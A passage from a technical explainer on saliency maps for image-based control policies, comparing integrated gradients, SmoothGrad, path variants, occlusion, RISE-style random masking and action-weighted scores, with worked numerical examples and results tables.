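6. Add up all the scores and compare the total with $f(x)-f(x')$. If they differ noticeably, increase $m$.

For most of their networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps brought the total within 5% of the correct value. A strongly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps. With a single step, the method reduces to the gradient at the frame multiplied by the frame's difference from the baseline. The true value is 1 in the braking example, and one step gives 0, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96.

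A map with 50 steps takes 50 backward passes, so a full set of maps for a six-component arm command, one for each component, takes 300. The images do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

The check in step 6 can expose a bad choice of steps. The slope of the earlier zigzag pixel alternates at every grey level between 0.012 and −0.008 degrees, averaging 0.002, so its true contribution over 100 grey levels is 0.2 degrees. Fifty even steps would all sample the same part of the zigzag and give either 1.2 or −0.8 degrees, while fifty-one would give about 0.2. Such an exact coincidence is unlikely in real networks because they are less regular.

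A correct total does not show that the individual scores are right, because large positive and negative errors on different pixels can cancel in the sum and still be visible in the map. The total depends only on the derivative along the line, which is one number per image, while the map has thousands.

### Why averaging removes speckle

Suppose that the derivative for a pixel consists of a steady part, which is the same all along the line, and noise that varies from image to image. The average keeps the steady part. If the noise has variance $s^2$ at each of $m$ images and a correlation of $r$ between any two of them, the variance of the average is

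$$\frac{1}{m^2}\big(m s^2 + m(m-1)\,r s^2\big) = \frac{s^2}{m}\big(1+(m-1)r\big).$$

The table gives the noise left in the average, as a standard deviation, when each gradient has a noise of 1.

| Correlation $r$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Averaging over 50 steps removes 86% of the noise if it is independent between steps, but 54% if it has a correlation of $r = 0.2$, and 250 more steps then barely help. However many steps there are, the noise cannot fall below $\sqrt{r}$ times its level in a single step. Adding images between the existing ones also helps little, because their gradients resemble those of their neighbours.

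It is hard to say how large $r$ is for a trained policy. The theory of shattered gradients suggests that gradients at distant images have low correlations in deep plain networks. But the straight path tends to raise these correlations, because the input to each first-layer ReLU changes linearly with $\alpha$. Each of those units therefore switches on or off at most once along the path, so the images share much of their first-layer activation pattern.

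In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) used a photograph of a house finch to compare the gradients at three points on the line with those at all the other points. They found that the gradients tended to correlate, so wrong directions did not fully cancel in the average. But they compared whole gradients, so part of the similarity must come from the steady component that the average is meant to keep.

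Averaging leaves regular patterns intact, such as the checkerboards that strided layers produce. These depend on a pixel's position on the grid, which is the same in every image along the line. In the minimal example with a two-by-two kernel, the function is linear, so the gradient never changes and the average has exactly the same grid of dots as a single gradient.

### The image in the map

IG averages each pixel's own derivatives along a path, not across neighbouring pixels, so nothing in the procedure makes adjacent scores similar. Any broad, even patches in a map come from the policy's gradients, from later processing such as blurring, or from the image itself.

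Like the multiplication in gradient times input, the factor $x_i-x'_i$ makes the frame's own edges appear on the map and gives every pixel equal to the baseline a score of zero. It also scales the remaining noise. In a night-time frame with a black baseline, it multiplies the average gradient by 10 for a pixel at grey level 10 and by about 250 for a pixel in a headlight. The dark parts of the map therefore look clean even if the gradients there are noisy.

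A fair test of the averaging therefore compares IG with the gradient multiplied by the same difference between input and baseline, not with the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues made this comparison for an image classifier with a black baseline and judged by eye that IG better reflected the objects' distinctive features. The multiplication therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement. Viewing the averaged gradient before this step is also useful, and Smilkov and colleagues showed their maps with and without the multiplication.

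### Speckle, noise and flicker

People call a map smooth in three senses. It may have little speckle, so that neighbouring pixels have similar scores. It may be stable, so that faint noise in the image barely changes it. Or it may be steady over time, so that it doesn't flicker between video frames. A map can be smooth in one sense but not the others. For example, a blurred map has little speckle but can still flicker.

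The evidence for IG is weakest on stability under noise. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) added faint random noise to each image ten times and recorded the largest change in the IG map, relative to the size of the original map. This change averaged 57% for the image classifier Inception-v3, 71% for VGG-19 and 81% for ResNet-50. These changes are substantial, but the study did not test plain gradients, so it doesn't show whether IG is more stable than they are.

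Geometry gives a reason to expect IG maps to be somewhat steady between frames. If two successive frames $x$ and $y$ have the same baseline, the images at position $\alpha$ on the lines from the baseline to each frame are only $\alpha\|x-y\|$ apart. Near the baseline, these images are almost identical and have nearly the same gradients. The steadiest part of an IG map therefore comes from the images that look least like what the camera saw. The effect is weaker when the baseline changes with every frame, as it does when the baseline is a blurred copy of the frame.

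Some flicker is informative. If a car brakes ahead and the policy switches from steering to slowing down, the map should change. Flicker can also come from which output the map explains. If it explains the score of whichever action the policy chooses, it jumps whenever that action changes, even if both actions' scores moved only slightly. Explaining the same action, or the same component of the command, throughout the video avoids this.

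### *SmoothGrad*

*SmoothGrad* needs no baseline, because it averages the gradients at $n$ copies of the observed frame with random Gaussian noise added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $\tilde f(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+\varepsilon)]$ be a smoothed policy, whose output is the average command over noisy copies of the frame. Under mild conditions, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, so $\nabla\tilde f(x)=\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$. As $n$ grows, the map approaches this gradient exactly, so it describes $\tilde f$, which differs from the policy $f$ that drives the car.

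Sarpong and Commey stress that this holds only for a signed average. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For the zigzag pixel, the signed average of the two slopes is 0.002, which is the correct trend. The average of their absolute values is 0.010, five times too high, because the fluctuations no longer cancel. It is therefore worth checking which order a software library follows.

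Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. Because the noisy copies are drawn independently, the error relative to the smoothed policy's gradient falls as $1/\sqrt n$, to 0.14 of its single-sample size at 50 samples and 0.10 at 100. Smilkov and colleagues also found the maps consistently more coherent than those of IG and plain gradients in a random sample of 200 photographs. But this noise has a standard deviation of 26 to 51 on a scale of 255 grey levels, which is visible as heavy grain, and a policy trained on clean frames may respond to it in ways that are irrelevant to real driving.

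Smoothing gives some protection against input noise, but the guarantee is weak. If the gradient's length never exceeds $K$, the *SmoothGrad* maps of two frames $x$ and $y$ can differ by at most about $0.8\,K\|x-y\|/\sigma$. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and changing each by one grey level moves the image a distance of 111. With $\sigma=38$, the bound is $2.3K$, which is useless because two gradients of length at most $K$ cannot differ by more than $2K$. The bound is much tighter when only a few pixels change.

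*SmoothGrad* also doesn't solve the saturation problem. Suppose the braking policy computes $s$ as twice the average of 100 obstacle pixels, which range from 0 to 1 and are all currently at 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on every pixel mostly cancels in the average and shifts $s$ by only about 0.04. The brake starts to respond when $s$ falls from 2 to 1, a drop about 25 times as large, so the map is still blank. IG reaches that point because it fades all 100 pixels together.

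Combining the two methods means computing IG for several noisy copies of the frame and averaging the maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made IG maps more coherent. With 50 noisy copies and 50 images along each IG path, it takes 2,500 backward passes.

### Noise from the flat part of the path

The IG path crosses the range where the output responds, but it usually also crosses a long stretch where the output has stopped responding. In Miglani and colleagues' example, a photograph of a harvester, the score for the correct class rose along the path from a grey baseline until $\alpha$ was about 0.33, then stayed nearly constant. One might expect this flat stretch to add little to the map.

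To test this, they split the line at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change and computed a separate map for each part. Because of completeness, the late part's scores add up to only 10% of the total. The table gives averages for three image classifiers, with sizes and similarities computed from 2,500 images. The faithfulness score compares deleting the highest-scoring pixels first with deleting the lowest-scoring ones first, and is higher when the order has more effect on the network's output. Instability is the relative change under faint noise.

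| Measure | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $\alpha$ at the split | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of late map relative to early map | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Similarity of full map to early map | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of full map to late map | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Faithfulness: early map | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness: full map | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
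| Faithfulness: late map | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Instability: early map | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Instability: full map | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Instability: late map | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The late part dominated the full map although the output barely changed there, and it was less faithful and less stable in all three networks. Kapishnikov and colleagues explain that the gradient is large because images with much higher and much lower scores lie close to any point on the line, but it points mostly in directions other than along the line. In their measurements, the full gradient was an order of magnitude longer than its component along the line. The large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel when summed across the image, but they leave visible scores on individual pixels.

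Miglani and colleagues suggest plotting the output along the line and comparing the full map with the map from its early part. The early map has its own drawback, because it shows how the network responds to a faded picture. With a split at 0.28, it uses only images with at most 28% of the frame's contrast.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) goes further in the same direction by concentrating on the part of the line where the output changes fastest. For one image, the gradient at $\alpha=0.02$ alone gave what the paper describes as an excellent explanation. The image is almost invisible at that point, so it is debatable whether this gradient explains the model's response to the original image.

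*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) measured where on the path several methods accumulate their scores, averaged over 100 images. IG accumulated most of its scores early, far from the real image. This is compatible with the results of Miglani and colleagues, because more than half of the scores can come from the first half of the path while more than half also come from after the output levels off at 0.28. Expected Gradients, which averages IG over many baselines drawn from the training data, accumulated its scores almost evenly along the path. The paper's own method accumulated most of its scores late.

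All of these experiments used image classifiers, so it is an open question whether control policies saturate in the same way. A steering angle might not rise and level off as the frame fades in. It could swing to the right before settling on the left, leaving no natural place to split the line. Plotting the command against $\alpha$ to check takes little extra compute, since step 3 already runs the policy on every image.

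The choice of output to explain matters here too. Miglani and colleagues point out that if the output is a probability $p$, its gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at $p=0.6$ and 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Explaining a probability therefore reduces the contribution of the flat stretch when the policy is nearly certain of its action, while explaining a raw score keeps that contribution in full. Clipping a steering output has the same effect as using a probability, because the clipped part of the line has no gradient. For a plain gradient map, it is usually better to explain the raw value, but the choice is less clear for IG.

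### Choosing a different path

If the straight line runs through regions with erratic gradients, another route might avoid them. Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, starts at the baseline. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives towards the frame. Pixels with large derivatives change last, when their derivatives may have shrunk. The scores still add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the frame and at the baseline, because the route still connects the two.

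To test Guided IG without human judgement, Kapishnikov and colleagues used closed paths, which run from an image through two random points and back to the image. They argue that every pixel's score should be zero on a closed path, since each path has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 paths, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a fifth of IG's for one network and about a quarter for the other two.

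Each step of the adaptive route depends on the gradients from the previous step, so the steps for a single frame cannot be computed in parallel. The method also loses linearity. Two action scores generally lead to different routes, so subtracting one score's map from the other's no longer gives the map for the difference between the scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues give a proof that Guided IG preserves symmetry, but Sarpong and Commey's survey lists symmetry as lost.

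Guided IG's maps are clean partly because the method is designed to find a path that minimizes the sum of all pixels' absolute contributions. Its step rule approximates this goal.

Other methods choose the intermediate images differently. Blur IG begins with a heavily blurred frame and gradually sharpens it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also goes from coarse to fine, but splits the image into components by singular value decomposition and adds the structurally important ones first. Several methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. To avoid the flat stretch, *IG2* (2024) constructs both the baseline and the path from the network's gradients.

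Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but average over baselines taken from it. They prove that with evenly spread baselines this is the same as multiplying each gradient by its $\alpha$, so gradients near the original baseline get little weight. If the noise is independent from point to point, its variance falls to a third and its standard deviation to 0.58 of its original value. A steady gradient shrinks more, to half its size, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the signal, and a map rescaled by its own maximum would look slightly worse. The weighting could help when most of the useful gradient lies close to the frame, but Miglani and colleagues found the opposite. The scores also no longer add up to the difference in the model's output between frame and baseline. Kamalov and colleagues tested the noise reduction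 on three functions of three variables, with artificial noise.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) works without a baseline image. It starts with the observed image and changes it step by step so that the network's predicted probabilities approach a uniform distribution, which represents having no information. The method follows the shortest route between the two distributions and penalises changes that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. It would suit a policy that chooses among a few discrete actions, but there is no uniform target distribution for a policy that outputs a single steering angle.

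Martino and Tschiatschek compared *FRInGe* with ten other methods on six image classifiers, and no method was best on every measure. *FRInGe* was usually best at matching the size of its scores to the network's confidence as pixels were added. Blur IG was best at ranking pixels, though they note that the test blurred the image much as Blur IG does. Plain IG was more stable than *FRInGe* under small input changes on four of the six networks.

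### Smooth maps and faithful maps

A map can be smooth and satisfy completeness without being faithful. If each of the $n$ pixels gets the same score, $(f(x)-f(x'))/n$, the map is as smooth as possible and its scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, as completeness requires, but it doesn't show which pixels the policy uses.

Kapishnikov and colleagues' experiments show how poorly a map's appearance can indicate its faithfulness to the network. They measured how well each method's scores separated the pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also tested a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all. They used a black baseline for every method that needs one. An anchor is a point where they forced Guided IG back onto the straight line.

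| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception) | Open Images photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| IG with *SmoothGrad* | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| Guided IG (20 anchors) with *SmoothGrad* | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.645 |

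On the ImageNet photographs, IG was only slightly better than the edge detector, and on Open Images it was worse. Agreement with human markings is thus a poor test of faithfulness, particularly for a method whose maps reproduce the image's edges. A second test by Kapishnikov and colleagues reveals the highest-scoring regions first and measures how quickly the network becomes confident, without using human markings. On this test, IG scored 0.499 on the Inception network, against 0.431 for the gradient and 0.371 for the edge detector, so its maps contain information about the network that edges alone don't.

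Smoothing helped on photographs, where a single object often fills much of the picture. On retina scans, where the signs of disease can be tiny, adding *SmoothGrad* lowered IG's score from 0.833 to 0.637, about the same as the edge detector's. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser maps suit such images better. Martino and Tschiatschek's spatial smoothing had a milder drawback. It improved most of the scores but blurred the object's outline in one example.

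Many control tasks are more like the retina scans than the photographs, because a distant pedestrian or the object a robot arm is reaching for may cover only a few dozen pixels. If such an object is missing from a smoothed map, an engineer should look at the unsmoothed map before concluding that the policy ignores it.

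## What does an occlusion map measure?

An occlusion map shows how the policy's output changes when something hides part of the frame. It needs only extra runs of the policy, whereas gradient and IG maps need derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the classifier relied on the object or its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of the correct breed fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face.

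The same procedure works for a policy:

1. Run the policy on the observed frame and store the explained output.
2. Cover one region of the frame with the chosen fill.
3. Run the policy again and record the change in output as the region's score.
4. Restore the frame, move to the next region and repeat.
5. Enlarge the finished grid of scores to the size of the frame by interpolation.

For a single signed output $f$, such as a steering angle, the score of region $R$ is $f(x)-f(x_R)$, where $x$ is the original frame and $x_R$ is the same frame with $R$ covered.

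This difference comes from a large change to the image, so saturation and small ripples matter less than they do for a gradient. In the earlier braking example, the gradient is zero at every obstacle pixel, but covering the whole obstacle takes the evidence $s$ from 2 to 0 and releases the brake, which gives the correct score of 1. The zigzag that dominated the gradient of one pixel can add at most 0.01 degrees to an occlusion score, however much the pixel's value changes.

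An occlusion score also equals the sum of the integrated-gradients (IG) scores computed with the covered frame $x_R$ as the baseline. Pixels outside the covered region are the same in $x$ and $x_R$, so their IG scores are zero. By completeness, the scores inside the region add up to $f(x)-f(x_R)$, which is the occlusion score. The occlusion score doesn't show how much each pixel in the region contributes to that total.

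Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the most probable label at each position of the square. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball". For a policy, the equivalent is a map of the commands it outputs at each position of the square. This map needs no extra runs and is often easier to interpret than a map of distances.

### Blur maps of game agents

A grey square brings new edges and colours into the frame, so Greydanus and colleagues blur each region instead. For the frame $I_t$ at time $t$ and the location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

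$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij}\odot(B_t-I_t),$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. $B_t$ is a copy of the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and $M_{ij}$ is a bell-shaped mask centred on the location, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The blurred copy thus replaces the original most strongly at the centre and fades out around it.

The action scores and the value estimate each get their own map:

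$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2,\qquad S_V(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\big(V(I_{1:t})-V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2.$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the set of logits, $V$ is the value estimate, and $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to the current one. The altered sequence $I'_{1:t}$ differs only in the current frame. Because the score squares the change, a region that shifts the logits ten times as far as another scores a hundred times as high, so weaker influences look faint on the map.

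Greydanus and colleagues argue that this score approximates a directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the image moves in one particular direction. Let $d=I'_t-I_t$ be the change that the blur makes and $\hat v=d/\|d\|$ its direction. For a small change,

$$S_\pi \approx \tfrac12\,\|d\|^2\,\big\|\nabla_{\hat v}\,\pi_u\big\|^2.$$

The blur restricts the change to one with a clear visual meaning, which a plain gradient does not do. In Pong, for example, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain. Greydanus and colleagues suspect that their maps are easier to interpret because of this restriction.

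The formula also contains the factor $\|d\|^2$, which depends on the image and not on the policy. Blurring an evenly coloured area leaves it unchanged, so $d$ is zero there and the area gets no score even if the policy depends on it. High-contrast objects start with an advantage. (The approximation can fail for a strong blur, but the measured difference in output is still exact.)

### Patch size and stride

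Occlusion maps usually look much smoother than gradient maps, mostly because neighbouring patch positions overlap. If a square patch is 8 pixels wide and moves one pixel at a time, two neighbouring positions share seven eighths of their pixels. Even if every pixel's contribution were independent random noise, neighbouring scores would have a correlation of 0.875, and the map would show soft blobs.

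Adding up contributions over a patch also suppresses speckle. If all 64 pixels in the patch push the command the same way, their combined effect is 64 times that of one pixel, whereas independent positive and negative effects typically add up to only 8 times. This helps if the question is about objects, but it means a smooth occlusion map is not evidence of a smooth policy.

Occluding whole patches lowers the map's resolution. A ball two pixels wide raises the score of every patch that touches it, so with the 8-pixel patch it appears as a blob nine pixels wide. The blob's size therefore depends mostly on the size of the patch.

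The stride, the distance between neighbouring patch positions, sets how densely the map samples the frame. If the stride is larger than the patch, some pixels are never covered. Greydanus and colleagues used a stride of 5 pixels and a mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so neighbouring masks overlap heavily and interpolating between scores is fairly safe. The user also chooses the mask's shape. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, counts this arbitrary choice among the method's drawbacks, since there is no reason to prefer a square to a circle.

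### Counting the runs

A 64-by-64 frame has 4,096 pixels, so placing a mask at every pixel takes 4,096 runs of the policy. Placing one at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 13 × 13 = 169 runs. Both cases need one more run for the unaltered frame. A gradient map takes a single backward pass, and a typical IG map takes about 50.

Occlusion's compute disadvantage relative to IG shrinks somewhat when the command has several components, because each run returns the whole command. For a six-part arm command, occlusion can produce a separate map for each part from the same 169 runs, while IG needs 300 backward passes.

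Computing time can determine how fine a map researchers use. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tuned patch sizes on ten game states. They scored the maps with insertion tests, in which higher is better, and accepted only settings that took at most about three seconds per map. The table shows some of the results. The scores are standardised sums, so it is safest to compare them only within one kind of patch.

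| Patch | Side or radius (pixels) | Seconds per map | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black square | 1 | 10.94 | 6.76 |
| Black square | 2 | 2.80 | 2.33 |
| Blurred circle | 1 | 22.84 | 2.21 |
| Blurred circle | 2 | 5.79 | 3.08 |
| Blurred circle | 3 | 2.62 | 0.94 |
| Blurred circle | 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Doubling the patch size cut the time to about a quarter. The best setting for both kinds of patch exceeded the time limit, so Huber and colleagues used the 2-pixel square and the 3-pixel circle instead. Small patches may have scored better partly because the test ranks individual pixels, which favors fine maps.

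### Random masks

A sliding patch hides one region at a time. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, at random, and work out afterwards which ones mattered. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with probability $p=0.5$.
2. Enlarge the grid by interpolation until it is slightly bigger than the image, then crop it at a random offset so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.
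3. Multiply the image by this mask, which dims the dropped cells to black, and run the network.
4. After $N$ masks, compute each pixel's score as an average of the masks, weighted by the outputs.

In symbols, if $M_k(i)$ is the value of mask $k$ at pixel $i$,

$$S_i=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_k)\,M_k(i).$$

If the masks are binary, this estimates the average output over the masks that keep pixel $i$, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also points out. For a steering policy, an irrelevant pixel therefore scores the average steering angle over all masked frames rather than zero. Subtracting that average makes the map easier to read.

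The cells are coarse because switching pixels off independently creates fine patterns that can change a network's output drastically, much as adversarial attacks do. Masking individual pixels also allows far more possible masks, so a good estimate needs more samples. Even with coarse cells, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one image classifier and 8,000 for another.

On the second classifier, *RISE* scored 0.727 on the insertion test, against 0.662 for a sliding window of 64 by 64 pixels with a stride of 8. On the deletion test, where lower is better, *RISE* scored 0.108 and the sliding window scored 0.142. But on a 224-by-224 image, that window has only 441 positions if it stays inside the frame, so *RISE* used about 18 times as many runs.

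Some *RISE* maps still had background noise, which Petsiuk and colleagues attribute partly to the limited number of masks. Part of the noise comes from dividing each pixel's score by $pN$, the expected number of masks that keep the pixel, instead of the actual number. If the output is the same for every mask, all pixels should get the same score, but with all-or-nothing masks the scores have a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$. For $p = 0.5$, this is 10% with 100 masks and 1.1% with 8,000. Dividing by the actual number removes this variation.

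### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues adapted random masking to robot policies in *Embodied Interpretability*. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) measures changes in the robot's action, and it credits them to the regions that a mask hides:

1. Make a blurred copy of the camera images.
2. Run the policy on the original images to get the action $a^*$.
3. Draw a coarse 7-by-7 mask $m_k$ and enlarge it to the size of the images.
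4. Keep the original where the mask is 1, use the blurred copy where it is 0, and run the policy to get the action $\hat a_k$.
5. Compute the squared distance $\delta_k=\|\hat a_k-a^*\|^2$ and add it to the map at every hidden pixel.
6. After $N$ masks, divide the map by $N(1-p)$.

In these occlusion maps, a pixel's score is the average squared change in the action over the masks that hide it. For a video, the maps are computed only at regular intervals and interpolated in between.

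Zhang and colleagues use 100 masks and $p=0.3$. Their algorithm defines $p$ as the probability of keeping a cell, so a mask blurs about 70% of the cells, or 34 of 49 on average. The division by $N(1-p)$ is only correct under that definition. However, their results table calls $p$ the "mask ratio", which suggests that 30% of each image is hidden. Someone who reproduces the method with 30% hidden would instead measure how much a region matters when most of the scene is still visible.

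Heavy masking also reduces contrast. Suppose only one cell matters, and hiding it changes the action by a squared distance of 1. That cell's expected score is 1, while every irrelevant cell has an expected score of 0.7, because 70% of the masks that hide it also hide the cell that matters. With 30% hidden, the irrelevant cells would score only 0.3. Zhang and colleagues correctly note that such a constant background does not affect the ranking of regions, but the sampling noise has to stay well below the gap between the relevant and irrelevant scores. With 100 masks, the noise is about 0.07 per score in this example.

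Zhang and colleagues divided by the expected count to keep the estimate unbiased and to avoid dividing by very small numbers. Neither reason matters much here, because with all-or-nothing masks, dividing by the actual count is also unbiased, and the chance that 100 such masks never hide a given cell is negligible.

Their choice of 100 masks is also debatable. They tried 50 to 200 masks with several values of $p$ and picked the combination that disturbed the robot's actions least, a criterion that favours gentle masks. The number of masks mainly affects whether a second random draw would give the same map, and their criterion doesn't test that.

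One ISS map took 5.18 seconds to compute, while a single run of the policy, a vision-language-action model called π0.5, took 0.079 seconds. The time per map grew in proportion to the number of masks, from 2.59 seconds for 50 masks to about 10.4 seconds for 200. In the simulator, the policy planned new actions every 0.4 seconds, and a map took about 13 times that long. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for offline analysis only.

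They also warn that the score assumes a single dominant course of action. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a slight blur may flip its choice from left to right, making the squared distance very large even though both routes are fine. A later section covers whether high scores on irrelevant regions go along with failed tasks.

### Weighting the change by its relevance to the action

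Scores that add up the changes in all action outputs can highlight regions that are irrelevant to the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the engine, playing White, moves its bishop to trap Black's queen and a rook. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so a map based on total change highlights it, even though it plays no part in the trap.

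Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state after covering or removing something. A softmax turns these values into shares $P(s,a)$ that add up to 1. The first quantity is the drop in the chosen action $\hat a$'s share, $\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$. The second is $K=1/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares of the other actions after and before the change, recalculated without $\hat a$. The score is their harmonic mean:

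$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

It is high only if the chosen action loses ground and the balance among the others stays roughly the same.

Suppose a driving agent assigns values of 2 to left, 1 to straight on and 1 to right, so it chooses left. The table compares three scores for three possible effects of covering a region.

| Effect of covering the region | Half squared distance over all values | Drop in the chosen value | SARFA |
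|---|---|---|---|
| All three values fall by 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only "left" falls by 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Only "straight on" rises by 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |

SARFA correctly ignores the first region, which affects how good the situation is but not what to do. $K$ is meant to suppress the third case, but the divergence there is only 0.11, so $K$ is 0.90 and barely lowers the score. In general, $K$ has little effect when $\Delta p$ is small, unless the divergence is very large. The result also depends on the units of reward, because multiplying all values by ten makes the softmax much more peaked.

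Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 72% with SARFA maps, 57% without a map, 41% with maps based on Greydanus and colleagues' score, and 25% with maps of the drop in the chosen move's value. This shows that SARFA highlighted pieces that were useful to players, but not that it accurately described the engine's computation.

Huber and colleagues tested the criticism of all-action scores on Atari agents. They replaced the weights of each agent's output layer with random ones, which should change a faithful map a lot. Greydanus and colleagues' map changed relatively little. Scoring only the chosen action made the map much more sensitive to this change, while replacing the blur with black made hardly any difference, so the weakness came from the scoring rule.

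Ignoring the value of the situation also has a drawback. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the game's score display, although all the other methods regularly did. The display is a good indicator of how well the game is going but has little bearing on which button to press.

### Masking whole objects

If software can find the objects in a frame, it can remove them one by one. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this for the game Ms. Pac-Man and scores each object by the resulting drop in the chosen action's value. A negative score marks a "bad" object, since removing it raises the predicted reward. The method needs one run per detected object, usually far fewer than 169, and each mask fits its object exactly.

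Detecting objects is the harder part. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how such methods use template matching, which searches the frame for copies of stored pictures. This works for game sprites that always look the same. *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) criticizes template matching because someone has to make a template for every object by hand, and instead trains a network to separate moving objects from the background without labels. With either method, the map can only show what the detector finds, so if a policy steers by a shadow and the detector doesn't pick out shadows, the map won't show the policy's reliance on it.

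### What an occlusion map misses

Covering one region at a time misses redundant inputs. If either lane line alone is enough to hold the lane, hiding one changes nothing, so both can score zero. The next section gives a numerical example. Puri and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, which also scores each feature separately. Random masks reduce the problem because they can hide both inputs at once. With ISS, about half of the masks hide any two given cells together.

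The policy may also be able to get the covered information from another camera view, the joint readings or earlier frames. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found that as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They concluded that the game is so predictable that the agent needs little information from each frame. But their agent has a memory, and their method blurs only the current frame, so the agent may still have been using the ball's position from earlier frames. When they shrank the memory's contents by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, though they caution that it may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. For a policy that takes a stack of frames, covering the region in every frame avoids part of the problem without running the policy more times.

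An occlusion map also can't separate effects within a single patch. A patch that covers both a gripper and the object it is reaching for gives one score for the pair. If the score is signed, opposite effects inside the patch cancel, so two strong influences on steering can produce a score near zero. Repeating the map with a smaller patch can separate them, but halving both the patch width and the stride takes about four times as many runs.

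Occlusion cannot show that the absence of something matters. Puri and colleagues give the example of an empty square that makes a chess move possible. A driving policy may head for a gap between two parked cars, but covering the gap with asphalt doesn't change the frame. Testing whether the gap matters requires adding something to the frame, such as a third car.

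## Why can the three maps contradict one another on the same image?

Gradient maps, integrated gradients (IG) and occlusion maps can contradict one another because each measures the policy's response at different images. A steering policy with only three inputs makes this easy to check by hand. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of the left and right lane markings and $x_3$ the brightness of the background, all on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The steering command is

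$$u=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)+0.2\,x_3.$$

The first term is the policy's evidence for a lane, capped at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same capped sum to show that gradients and removing one input at a time can both miss inputs that matter. In the frame (0.8, 0.8, 0.5), the markings add up to 1.6, so the first term is 1 and the command is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

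| Map | Left marking | Right marking | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion of one region at a time, black fill | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
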